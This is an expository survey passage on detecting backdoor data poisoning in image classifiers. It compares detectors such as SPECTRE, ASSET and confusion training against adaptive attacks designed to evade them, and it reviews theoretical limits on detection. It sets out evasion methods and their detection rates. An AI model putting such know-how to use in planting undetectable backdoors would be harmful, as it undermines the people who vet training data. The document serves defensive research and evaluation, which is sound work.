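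The trusted images must also resemble the suspect data. Qi and colleagues drew theirs from the test images of the same benchmark, as did Pan and colleagues. This is about as close a match as possible. Pan and colleagues also used ASSET to search CIFAR-10 for poisoned images with trusted images from other datasets. With CIFAR-100, ASSET found 98.6% of the poisoned images. With STL-10, it found 87.3% and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the clean images. With GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, it flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones.

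The STL-10 result is the most worrying for a company that wants to take its own photographs. STL-10 has nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10, while CIFAR-100 has different classes but draws on the same original collection of pictures as CIFAR-10. ASSET's performance may therefore depend more on how the pictures were made than on what they show. In-house photographs of the right objects could still be a poor match for a dataset collected from the web.

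## How the detectors fare against attacks designed to evade them

Most of the detection rates given so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. But researchers publish their detectors, often with the code, so an attacker can study them before poisoning the dataset. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester designs an attack around the detector's assumptions, runs it, and reports how much of the poisoned data the detector finds and whether the backdoor survives.

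### Why results on known attacks do not carry over

Tests on known attacks measure how often each attack still succeeds after the defender has removed the flagged examples and retrained the model. Papers usually average these success rates, but an attacker who knows the detector looks for the attack with the highest one. If a hypothetical detector stops 19 of 20 attacks completely and the twentieth still succeeds 95% of the time, the average success rate is below 5%, but the attacker will use the twentieth attack.

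Nobody can compute the maximum of R, because that would require listing every possible attack. An adaptive test only gives a lower limit on that maximum. If an attack gets through, the detector has a weakness, but a failed attack is fairly weak evidence in the detector's favour because a better one might have worked.

A fair test uses an attack designed to evade the detector being tested, since an attack designed against an older method may not violate a newer method's assumptions. The attack must also plant a working backdoor, because harmless poison is easy to hide. Testers should therefore report attack success both with and without the detector. They also need to run an ordinary attack with a similar trigger and the same amount of poison. Without that comparison, they cannot tell whether the detector failed because the attack was designed to evade it or because there was so little poison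 to find. Testers should run the detector on more than one network, with settings its designers would accept.

### Four detectors and eight attacks

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) meets most of these conditions. Earlier researchers had hidden poison from detectors, but most assumed that the attacker also controls the training. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls only part of the data could do the same.

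The researchers tested spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 150 poisoned images in the target class, or 0.3% of the dataset. They averaged the results over three training runs. Six of the attacks already existed, and the researchers designed the other two, "adaptive blend" and "adaptive patch", which violate latent separability by keeping the trigger from dominating the network's representation of the poisoned images.

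The table gives detection rates in its first four columns of figures and attack success rates in the last two.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Blended pattern | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 89.0% | 5.7% |
| ISSBA (trigger differs by image) | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 95.3% | 1.0% |
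| Dynamic (trigger differs by image) | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 93.6% | 1.6% |
| Source-specific | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive blend | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 76.5% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive patch | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.5% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE shows most clearly why results on known attacks are a poor guide to results on new ones. It found at least 96% of the poison in each of the first six rows but almost none in the last two. The first six include the source-specific attack, which was designed to evade older detectors. SPECTRE found all of that attack's poison, so even success against an evasive attack did not predict success against a new one.

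The other three detectors were unreliable even on the ordinary attacks. Several of their averages are close to one third or two thirds, probably because the detector found nearly all the poisoned examples in some of the three runs and none in the others. Activation clustering's result on the clean-label attack fits this explanation. Attack success after retraining averaged 62.2%, about what it would be if the detector had worked in one run and failed completely in the other two. A developer who runs the detector once cannot tell whether it worked.

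These results come from conditions that favoured the detectors. Qi and colleagues gave spectral signatures and SPECTRE the true number of poisoned images. They also trained networks with and without random changes to the images, and reported the result that was better for the detector.

The researchers ran two further checks on whether the comparison was fair to the ordinary attacks. The count of 150 images for the adaptive attacks leaves out altered images that keep their correct labels, so the researchers also tested the ordinary attacks with 300 altered images each. SPECTRE still found at least 98.7% of the poison. The adaptive patch attack also uses different marks from the ordinary patch attack. When the researchers used the adaptive attack's marks without its measures to suppress separation, SPECTRE found 94.7% of the poison, which suggests that those measures explain most of its failure.

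The pattern was similar on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where SPECTRE found all the poison in two ordinary attacks and none in the adaptive ones. The results on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, are less informative about evasion, because SPECTRE found no poison in the adaptive attacks but also none in three of the four ordinary ones. Spectral signatures did best on that dataset, removing 43.0% of the adaptive blend poison and 74.4% of the adaptive patch poison, but they also removed 18% and 25% of the clean images, respectively.

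Surprisingly, when the network used on CIFAR-10 was changed to VGG-16, spectral signatures found more than half of the poison in both adaptive attacks, while the three newer methods found none. SPECTRE is clearly better than spectral signatures at detecting ordinary attacks, but it may not be better when an attacker is trying to evade detection.

### What the attacker gives up

Hiding the poison makes the backdoor harder for the network to learn. Qi and colleagues varied how strongly the adaptive blend attack suppresses the separation between poisoned and clean data. At the weakest level, the backdoor worked 89.0% of the time without a defence, but SPECTRE found 67.3% of the poison, and the backdoor worked only 9.1% of the time after retraining. At the strongest level, SPECTRE found none of the poison, but the backdoor worked only 56.5% of the time even without a defence. The main comparison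 uses a level between these two.

The adaptive attacks succeeded less often than ordinary ones, but the difference varied a lot between settings. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of adaptive blend was 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the ordinary blended attack, while adaptive patch was about one point below the ordinary attack that used the same marks. On the ImageNet subset, the drop for adaptive blend was 32 points. On GTSRB, adaptive patch worked 63.1% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary patch. A 63% success rate may still be plenty for an attacker who can try more than once or needs only a single mistake from the model.

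The attacker also has to use few poisoned images. The detection rate for adaptive blend stayed below 30% with up to 200 poisoned images, but both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect as the number approached 1,000, or 2% of the dataset. With that many examples of the trigger, the network learns a strong response to it despite the suppression. But using few poisoned images was not enough by itself to evade detection, since SPECTRE still found 84.0% of them when the ordinary blended attack used only 50.

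Evading a detector therefore weakens the attack, so even a detector that can be beaten is of some use. SPECTRE removes nearly all of the poison if the attacker ignores it. An attacker who evades it can use only small amounts of poison and usually gets a less reliable backdoor. How much this helps depends on the attacker, and evasion weakened the adaptive patch attack on CIFAR-10 too little to deter anyone.

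Qi and colleagues also used the true labels, which mark each image as poisoned or clean, to find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups in the representation. The groups lay much closer together in the adaptive attacks than in the ordinary ones, but their distributions still differed. A defender can't draw the same boundary without those labels, but a detector that makes better use of the representation, or a network that spreads the groups further apart, might still separate them.

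### The same attacks on a larger network

A larger network restored much of SPECTRE's performance. In their later work on confusion training, Qi and colleagues ran the same two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, which has about 11.2 million parameters, while the network in the earlier comparison had about 270,000. SPECTRE found 90.2% of the adaptive blend poison and 77.8% of the adaptive patch poison, and attack success after retraining fell to 3.9% and 1.1%, respectively.

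Part of this improvement may come from a cut-off that removes more images, since SPECTRE removed 2.0% of the clean images in these runs, compared with 0.5% in the earlier ones. But the network itself also seems to matter. The researchers' plots show much stronger separation in the larger network, and spectral signatures improved against adaptive blend from 13.3% to 51.6% while removing about as many clean images as before. The 51.6% result varied widely between runs.

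These numbers weaken the earlier conclusion, because the two attacks defeated SPECTRE with a particular small network and a tight cut-off, not in general. But the numbers don't justify relying on SPECTRE either. On GTSRB it found none of the adaptive poison with the larger network, and activation clustering and SCAn found none on either dataset.

The set-up made just as much difference to the detection of an older attack. SCAn found all the source-specific poison on CIFAR-10 in the earlier comparison and none in the later one. Four researchers worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. Detection rates against evasive attacks are hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the network and settings.

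### Detectors that rely on other signals

An attack designed to violate latent separability may leave other traces. The confusion-training experiments include two detectors that look for such traces. SentiNet searches each image for a small region that determines the network's prediction. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it found 94.4% of the adaptive patch poison but only 1.4% of the adaptive blend poison, which has no such region. The other detector searches the images for unnatural frequency patterns and needs no network trained on the suspect data. It found 65.3% of the adaptive patch poison and 78.0% of the adaptive blend poison. Finding 65.3% of the patch poison was not enough to remove the backdoor, which still worked 98.5% of the time after retraining.

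An attack can also defeat a detector it wasn't designed to evade. STRIP overlays each image with others and checks whether the model's prediction stays unusually stable. In the experiments on latent separability, Qi and colleagues found that STRIP caught all the poisoned images in the ordinary patch attack but only 21.3% in the adaptive one. They suggest that weakening the link between trigger and label also removes the stability that STRIP relies on.

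Running several detectors together might force an attacker to violate several assumptions at once. But the false positives would add up. SentiNet alone flags 5% of the clean images, and STRIP flags about 10%.

### A clean-label attack that hides its trigger

Some attacks evade detectors they weren't designed to evade. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack meant to get past people who inspect the data. The poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and are correctly labeled. The attack also violates some detectors' assumption that the trigger is visible somewhere in the training set. In one experiment, it cut the model's accuracy from 98% to 40% when the trigger appeared on new images.

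Spectral signatures missed most of the poison when Saha and colleagues ran the method on their data. This may be because the developer in their scenario adapts a network that someone else has already trained. Tran and colleagues had argued that the spectral signature arises because training amplifies the trigger, and a short adaptation gives training less opportunity to do so. The poison's rarity is very unlikely to be the reason, since the target class in the standard set-up held 100 poisoned images and 800 clean ones, a much larger share of poison than in many of the attacks that spectral signatures had detected.

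The same kind of attack looked easier to defend against in the transfer-learning tests by Pan and colleagues. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned and only the last layer trainable, spectral signatures found 53.6% of the poison, SPECTRE 74.4%, confusion training 82.4% and ASSET 95.6%. Even spectral signatures reduced attack success from 56.4% to 16.9%. Saha and colleagues used different data and a different network, so both results can be right.

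### Confusion training

Confusion training did better than the four older detectors against the two adaptive attacks. Qi and colleagues report detection rates of 96.0% and 96.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.2% and 98.3% on GTSRB, with false-positive rates of at most 3.5%. After retraining, the attacks succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, detection rates on CIFAR-10 fell to 84.3% for adaptive patch and 92.7% for adaptive blend. The method also removed 17% and 21% of the clean images, but retraining still eliminated both backdoors.

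These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attacks were designed to evade detectors that look for separate groups in an ordinarily trained network. Confusion training deliberately changes the network. An attack aimed at confusion training would have to violate that method's main assumption, which is that the network can still learn the trigger once ordinary features no longer predict the label.

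Qi and colleagues tested confusion training on two existing attacks that fit this assumption poorly. In the first, the trigger shifts each class to the next, so the network must recognise the original class to produce the attacker's label. Confusion training found 86.6% of the poisoned images. In the second, the trigger is a rotation of the whole picture, which adds no foreign mark for the network to learn, and confusion training found 83.6%. Both attacks poisoned 1% of the dataset. Roughly 70 and 80 poisoned images remained, respectively, but attack success after retraining was only 5.7% and 7.2%.

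Confusion training passed both tests, but nobody had optimised either attack against it. Even so, detection fell about ten percentage points below its worst result on the ordinary attacks. An attacker who targeted confusion training could probably push detection lower, and Qi and colleagues say their analysis may lead to stronger attacks.

Narcissus, a known attack, already does much worse damage. Confusion training missed it completely in the ASSET comparison by Pan and colleagues. Four of the five researchers behind ASSET also worked on Narcissus, so they knew the attack well and had an interest in a detector that could catch it. That doesn't make the result wrong, but the choice of attacks in such a comparison is rarely neutral.

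### ASSET against an attacker who knows it

Pan and colleagues went further than the other researchers discussed here by attacking their own detector, ASSET, directly. They altered the poisoned images from the seven attacks in their main comparison so that ASSET would rate them as clean. This violates ASSET's assumption that a model responds differently to poisoned images than to trusted ones.

They considered two attackers. One has full knowledge, including the design of every network and the defender's trusted images. The other knows the method and the data but has to guess which network the defender uses. The table's first three columns of figures are detection rates, and the last two show attack success for the attacker with full knowledge.

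| Attack | Original attack | Attacker guesses the network | Attacker has full knowledge | Attack success without ASSET | Attack success after ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.5% | 99.7% | 60.6% | 93.1% | 58.3% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 83.7% | 8.4% |
| Warped images | 90.7% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 41.2% | 11.4% |
| ISSBA | 95.6% | 90.6% | 80.6% | 84.1% | 22.5% |
| Clean-label with distortion | 96.2% | 98.6% | 41.4% | 95.6% | 20.3% |
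| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 96.6% | 96.4% | 85.4% | 34.2% | 2.4% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 92.0% | 100% | 36.0% | 25.3% | 5.5% |

An attacker with full knowledge lowered ASSET's average detection rate from 95.8% to 66.8%. In the patch attack, nearly 1,000 of the 2,500 poisoned images stayed in the dataset. Pan and colleagues count a defence as failed if the attack still succeeds more than 20% of the time. By that measure, ASSET failed in three of the seven cases, two of them narrowly.

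The alterations also weakened some triggers so much that the backdoor usually failed even without a defence. The success rate of Narcissus fell from 99.7% to 25.3%, and that of the warping attack from 99.4% to 41.2%. This explains how ASSET could miss 64% of the Narcissus images and still leave a model on which the attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time.

Pan and colleagues argue that a further step makes ASSET robust even to attackers with full knowledge. The defender uses the flagged images to train the model away from the attacker's labels, which reduced attack success to 3.2% or less in all seven cases. This repairs the model but does not give the developer a clean dataset to use elsewhere. It also lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 5.1 percentage points in six of the cases. In the seventh, the clean-label attack with distortion, ASSET had wrongly flagged 37.3% of the clean images, and accuracy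 fell from 93.9% to 71.2%.

Their other suggestion is to keep the network's design secret. When the attacker prepared the images for ResNet-18 and the defender used VGG-16, attack success after filtering stayed below 9% in all seven runs. In one of them, however, ASSET flagged 47.1% of the clean images. The researchers tested only this one mismatch, so it is unclear how well secrecy would protect against an attacker who can make a good guess at the design.

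Even the test with full knowledge may overstate ASSET's robustness. The attacker tailored the images to a detector trained on the original poison, but Pan and colleagues then trained a new detector on the altered images. An attacker who accounted for this retraining might do better.

### SCR, SAGE and the question of who runs the tests

Yang and colleagues report high detection rates for SCR, including on source-specific poison, but that attack was designed to evade older detectors such as activation clustering. A proper test of SCR would require an attack that prevents the poisoned images from sharing a common shift.

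SAGE depends on the remaining poison resembling the poison the defender has already confirmed. Han and colleagues tested it on clean-label attacks in which one attacker made all the poison in the same way, so their results don't cover an attacker who expects some of the poison to be found and makes the rest different. Narcissus, one of the attacks they used, came out three years before SAGE, so it can't have been designed to evade SAGE.

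The 2026 comparisons are most useful for judging the older detectors. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, SCAn failed on source-specific attacks. This agrees with the later of the two CIFAR-10 results described above and suggests that the earlier perfect score was the exception. Tamang's comparison used an ordinary square as the trigger, so it doesn't test evasion.

Neither comparison is fully independent, since Yang and colleagues and Tamang each proposed a detector of their own. Nearly all the evidence here has the same limitation. Researchers have good reason to look for settings in which their own attack succeeds, and little reason to spend months breaking their own detector. The failures of SPECTRE and ASSET are therefore easier to trust than the successes of confusion training. One working attack is enough to show a failure, and other researchers can repeat it, while the reported successes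 depend on how hard the detector's developers tried to defeat it.

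## What can be detected in principle and what must be assumed

Every detector described so far relies on some assumption, and most failed when an attacker violated it. Theoretical work shows that no detector can avoid assumptions and still handle every possible dataset and attack, but the proofs do not rule out detectors with a narrower task.

### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data without knowing how natural images are distributed. They generated images of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. The labels stayed correct, and a cat in a hat is at least somewhat plausible. Yet the hat worked as a trigger, because a network trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else.

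Their other example is of features that an attacker can exploit without changing the training data. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary network predict "tennis ball". Similarly, adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer".

A detector that sees only the dataset cannot always distinguish a backdoor from honest data. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor using pictures of cats in hats, and an honest photographer who likes cats in hats produces exactly the same set of pictures. The detector must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. To do better, the defender needs information from outside the dataset, such as who supplied the pictures, or an assumption about what honest datasets look like.

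But the argument doesn't show that every trigger is hard to tell from a natural feature. Honest people rarely produce hundreds of pictures of trucks that all have the same yellow square and the label "frog", and even this weak assumption makes such an attack detectable. A trusted set could also help detect hats used as a trigger, because it would show how often cats in ImageNet normally wear them. Khaddaj and colleagues ran detectors only on CIFAR-10 with artificial triggers, so they did not measure whether existing methods would miss the hats.

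The tennis ball is a natural backdoor, like those Tao and colleagues found, so a detector that flags nothing is correct. Deleting the training images that cause it is not a solution, because the model is supposed to recognise tennis balls.

### Four assumptions and how they fail

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumptions each one requires. One is Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), by Jin and co-authors, which is based on how training examples affect the model's behaviour, not on representations.

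| Assumption | Defences that rely on it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples are separable in the representation | Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering | Attacks designed to make the two groups overlap |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | Searches for triggers of that form | A trigger of another form that is still hard to notice, such as a hat |
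| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | ISPL | Clean-label attacks, whose pictures can still teach the network about their class |
| Features shared by many clean examples are enough for good accuracy | Votes among models trained on separate parts of the data | Datasets in which many useful features are rare |

Voting can provide guaranteed protection against poisoned examples without detecting them. In a method by Levine and Feizi, the defender splits the training set into parts, trains a model on each, and takes the majority answer. A poisoned example can change only one model's vote, so 100 of them cannot overturn a lead of more than 200 votes. However, each model sees very little data. To withstand 100 poisoned examples, even a unanimous vote must come from more than 200 models, which leaves each model fewer than 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. According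 to Khaddaj and colleagues, the method can therefore guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples while keeping competitive accuracy.

### The backdoor as the strongest feature

They propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. A *feature* here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains a hat. Its *support* is the set of training examples that have the property.

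To define strength, imagine training many networks on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average output for examples with the feature when the subset contains exactly k other examples with it. The output is the margin, which is the network's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. The *strength* of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example with the feature adds to the margin. Without any poison in the subset, a network rarely gives a triggered image the attacker's label, so the margin starts low. If the attack works, the margin ends high, so it must rise somewhere in between.

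Khaddaj and colleagues assume that, as training examples with a given feature are added, the model's performance on inputs with that feature improves faster for the trigger than for any other feature that appears in as many examples. If a natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one. This is not quite right, because the attacker knows the planted trigger and intends to use it, so the defender still needs to find it. Their example of a strong natural feature is a rare dog breed, since adding a few pictures of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A detector that removes examples with the strongest feature might therefore delete the pictures of that breed.

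The detector works as follows:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. For each example z, fit a linear formula that predicts the margin on z from the list of examples in the subset. Its weight w(z, i) estimates how much including example i raises the margin on z.
3. Search for a group whose members raise one another's margins much more than other examples do. Start with a random group and keep swapping one member for one outsider as long as this improves the group.
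4. Repeat the search 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes between 10 and 5,120.
5. Score each example by how often it appears in the resulting groups, giving more weight to small groups, and remove the 10% of examples with the highest scores.

The estimated strength of a group is the average weight between its members minus the average weight that outsiders have on them. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned examples are exactly the strongest group of their size p if their strength exceeds that of every other such group by

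δ > 2pC√ε · n^(1/4).

Here n is the size of the dataset, ε is the mean squared error of the linear formulas, and C is a constant. Replacing one poisoned image in the group with a clean one gives another group that is almost as strong, so δ can only be tiny, and the formulas would have to be extremely accurate to meet this condition. The proof also requires the defender to know p and find the strongest group exactly. A commercial solver took several days on a simplified version of that search, so the practical detector uses swaps and has no guarantee.

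The strongest-feature detector still worked well against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, half of them clean-label. Attack success after retraining was at most 3.6%, compared with 15.7% to 99.2% without a defence. ISPL did slightly better against six of the attacks, but left success rates of 9.9% and 26.1% in two clean-label attacks. The strongest-feature detector lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Removing 10% of the data when only 1.5% is poisoned discards at least 4,250 clean images, a false-positive rate of at least 8.6%.

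In one of the eight attacks, the main assumption initially failed. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the dataset, so a random half contained about 1,250 poisoned images. Networks trained on such a half learned the backdoor completely, so one more poisoned image had almost no effect. The estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with at least 0.97 in the other attacks. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. But Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the problem by comparing the estimates with the list of poisoned images, which a real defender does not have.

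A defender could try several subset sizes, but each size requires training another 100,000 networks. Training that many took about a day on 16 V100 graphics processors (GPUs), because each small network needed only 40 seconds. If each network took an hour on one GPU, the same procedure would take more than eleven years of GPU time.

### A proof that no detector works against everything

The hat argument does not settle whether a defender who knew enough about clean data could detect every attack. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that even complete knowledge of clean data would not be enough.

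In their model, clean examples come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones from a distribution P_b. A dataset of N examples is equally likely to be clean or poisoned. In the poisoned case, the attacker replaces each example with a poisoned one with probability γ. The detector classifies the dataset as clean or poisoned, and its risk is its probability of error, so random guessing has a risk of one half.

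A detector is *universal* if one fixed procedure, designed without knowledge of P_b, keeps the risk at or below a limit α for every pair of P₀ and P_b whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. With β = 0.001, the distributions of clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap, and a defender who knew both could tell the examples apart almost perfectly.

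Pichler and colleagues give the detector the whole training set and exact knowledge of P₀, which is more than any trusted set could provide. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing on some permitted pair. If the number is finite, |X|, a universal detector needs

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/(2α))).

For large |X|, this is roughly √(β|X| log(1/(2α))). The square root arises as in the birthday problem. Suppose that all possible images are equally likely under P₀, and the attacker secretly selects one in a thousand of them and draws all the poisoned images from this pool. The distributions are then 0.999 apart, but to a defender who does not know the pool, each poisoned image looks like an ordinary draw from P₀. The only clue is repeated images, which are more common than under P₀ because the pool is smaller. The pool contains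 β|X| images, so repeats become likely only when the number of draws approaches √(β|X|).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound for images the size of CIFAR-10's is more than 10^3697 training examples. For black-and-white MNIST digits it is 10^116, and for Adult, a tabular dataset, it is 10^9. Iris, a table of measurements of 150 flowers, is the only one of the eight datasets Pichler and colleagues list with a bound small enough to meet in practice.

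They also prove a positive result for small |X|. A detector that knows P₀ can keep its risk at or below α if

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²).

The defender can count how often each possible example occurs and compare the counts with those expected under P₀. If there are only ten possible examples and a tenth of the data is poisoned, about 26,500 training examples are enough for α = 0.1. For Iris, however, the formula requires more than 40 trillion, even if every example is poisoned. There is a wide gap between the two results, and neither shows whether universal detection is possible for Iris.

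For some restricted families of distributions, a defender might be able to learn from clean data alone to recognise datasets that contain foreign material, with an error approaching the best possible. Where this is possible, a detector with the training set and enough trusted examples can come arbitrarily close to the risk of one that knows both P₀ and P_b. The theorem does not identify such a family for photographs or give the number of trusted examples needed.

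The impossibility proof covers a worst case in which images are drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values, and real photographs are nothing like that. The proof also doesn't require the poison to have any effect on a trained model. Detecting only working backdoors is easier, and the theorem does not rule it out.

Pichler and colleagues construct one working backdoor that evades a particular kind of detector, which projects two-class data onto one direction and tests whether the distribution has changed. An attacker who knows the direction can give poisoned points the wrong label and move them so that the projected distribution stays the same. With half of 150 examples poisoned, the test detected no significant change (p = 0.24), although the poison changed the classifier's decision boundary.

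They conclude that designers should make specific assumptions about the attacker or the data, and that tests should let the attacker adapt to the detector. They also say that their result does not rule out detection in specific scenarios.

### Filtering and robust training

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) assume that the defender knows the full set of changes that the attacker might use as a trigger, such as all small changes to pixel values. They also assume that none of these changes alters an input's true label. Their model has two classes, and the attacks are dirty-label.

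Whether a backdoor is possible depends on a quantity called memorization capacity, which is the number of separate regions, outside the real data, that a model could label arbitrarily while still classifying all the real data correctly. An attack can succeed exactly when the allowed triggers can move inputs into at least one such region. For example, if a linear classifier takes d numbers as input but real data varies in only s dimensions, its capacity is at least d − s, and the attacker can hide the trigger in an unused dimension. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can be very close to zero.

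Manoj and Blum then compare two ways to defend a model. Both aim for a low *robust loss*, the share of inputs that the model would misclassify under at least one allowed trigger.

- *Filtering* means removing enough poisoned examples that training for low robust loss on the rest produces a model with low robust loss on new data.
- *Robust generalisation* means producing such a model by any method at all.

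A defender with a good filter can produce a robust model by filtering the data and then training on what remains. Manoj and Blum prove this for datasets with up to a third of the examples poisoned, if the filter keeps nearly all the clean ones. They also prove the converse, that any method of producing a robust model can be turned into a filter. Intuitively, the trigger doesn't change a robust model's prediction, so the prediction differs from a poisoned example's wrong label, and the defender can discard the examples where the two differ. The proof of the converse applies to datasets with up to a sixth of the examples poisoned, and the training method must tolerate twice the actual share of poisoned examples. They attribute the factor of two to a limitation of their analysis.

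Under these assumptions, a defender cannot avoid the difficulty of filtering by using a cleverer training method. However, the equivalence mainly concerns how much data each task needs. It extends to computing time only if the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently, which may be impossible in some settings. Filtering in this sense can also leave a few poisoned examples in the data if they do no harm.

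Under the same assumptions, a defender can avoid having to identify individual poisoned examples by training for low robust loss on the suspect data. If the loss becomes low, the model resists every allowed trigger, and if it stays high, the defender rejects the dataset. In a test on MNIST, the robust training loss rose with the share of poison, as the theory predicts. But all these results depend on the defender's list of possible triggers. They would not help against the hat attack, because it leaves the labels correct and few defenders would have put hats on the list.

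### Comparing a suspect dataset with a clean one

Two recent detectors have guarantees based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns almost any measure of strangeness into a test with a known error rate. Suppose a defender has 99 clean examples and receives one more from the same source. The new example has a 5% chance of being among the five strangest of the 100, whatever the distribution of the data, as long as there are no ties. The examples only have to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

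Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, use this method to compare a suspect dataset with one that is known to be clean. Their Conformal Separability Test checks one input at a time:

1. Train a model on each dataset.
2. For each possible label, use each model to compute a p-value, the share of reference examples that are at least as strange as the input with that label.
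3. For each model, list the labels with a p-value above ε.
4. Flag the input if the two lists have no label in common.

If the two datasets are independent and each is exchangeable, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% for ε = 0.05. Detection is guaranteed for attacks that are *effective* on an input at some level r. An attack is effective if the model trained on clean data gives the attacker's label a p-value below both r and the p-value of the true label, while the model trained on poisoned data gives the attacker's label a p-value above r and every other label a p-value of r or less. At ε = r, the poisoned model's list then contains only the attacker's label, and the clean model's list doesn't contain it.

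The guarantee therefore follows almost directly from the definition of "effective". It still has some content, because if an attack confidently changes a model's answer, someone with a clean model can detect the change, however much computing power the attacker has. The guarantee doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which also covers poison that has no effect on a model.

The clean dataset is a large requirement. In the experiments by Esfandiari and colleagues, it was the same dataset before poisoning, and a developer who had that version could train on it instead. The test makes more sense for a source that was once clean and has since changed. The theorem also requires the attacker's label to differ from the true one, so it does not cover clean-label poison. Both models would label a cat in a hat as a cat, so the test would probably flag none of the training pictures.

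Esfandiari and colleagues tested a patch trigger on 500 poisoned and 500 clean held-out images. Compared with the best earlier detector they considered, the test missed 0.5 percentage points less of the poison on CIFAR-10 but 1.2 points more on GTSRB. Its false-positive rate was 0.2 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points lower on GTSRB. However, they chose new images to poison in every pass through the training data, which an attacker who supplies a fixed dataset cannot do. On CIFAR-10, the test also flagged 9.8% of the images with the trigger when both training sets were clean, so a flag does not prove that anyone has tampered with the suspect dataset.

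### A guarantee that depends on the size of the trigger

*RPP* describes a detector that needs only a small clean calibration set, typically 100 images. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image three times, and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. A trigger tends to keep the prediction stable, so the detector flags images with unusually small changes. The defender sets the threshold so that roughly a fraction α of the calibration images fall below it.

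The paper has a theorem for each type of error. The theorem on detection says that the method will find a poisoned image if the size of its trigger, ‖δ‖, is at least

σ[Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)].

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability of the target class is p when the image has the trigger, and p̄ is an upper limit on that probability when the image has noise but no trigger. ζ is an upper limit on the poisoned image's score. The theorem also assumes that noise lowers the probability of the target class when the trigger is present.

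This guarantee looks weaker than it sounds. The proof shows that the score is at least p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) + ‖δ‖/σ). A large trigger makes this lower bound small, but the score can still be high. If the threshold is 0.1 and noise cuts the probability of the target class from 1 to 0.5, the score is at least 0.5. That is above the threshold, so the detector misses the image however large the trigger is. The theorem excludes this case only by taking ζ as an upper bound on the score. In practice, the defender cannot observe ζ and uses the detection threshold instead, which amounts to assuming that the detector will flag the image.

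The other theorem limits the false-positive rate to α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images. For α = 0.05 and n = 100, the limit is 6.0%. The measured rates for a simple trigger were often much higher:

| Dataset | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.8–100% | 1.2–23.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.4–99.9% | 5.9–29.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.3–100% | 2.0–31.2% |
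| ImageNet10 | 84.5–96.7% | 11.6–24.6% |

The ranges cover datasets with classes of equal size and datasets whose largest class is up to 200 times the size of the smallest. On ImageNet10, even the lowest false-positive rate is nearly twice the limit. A likely reason is that the suspect and calibration images are not exchangeable. The network has trained on the suspect images but not on the calibration images, so its predictions may be more stable under noise for clean suspect images than for calibration images. An unlucky choice of calibration images cannot explain the high rate, because it would typically shift the rate by only two or three percentage points.

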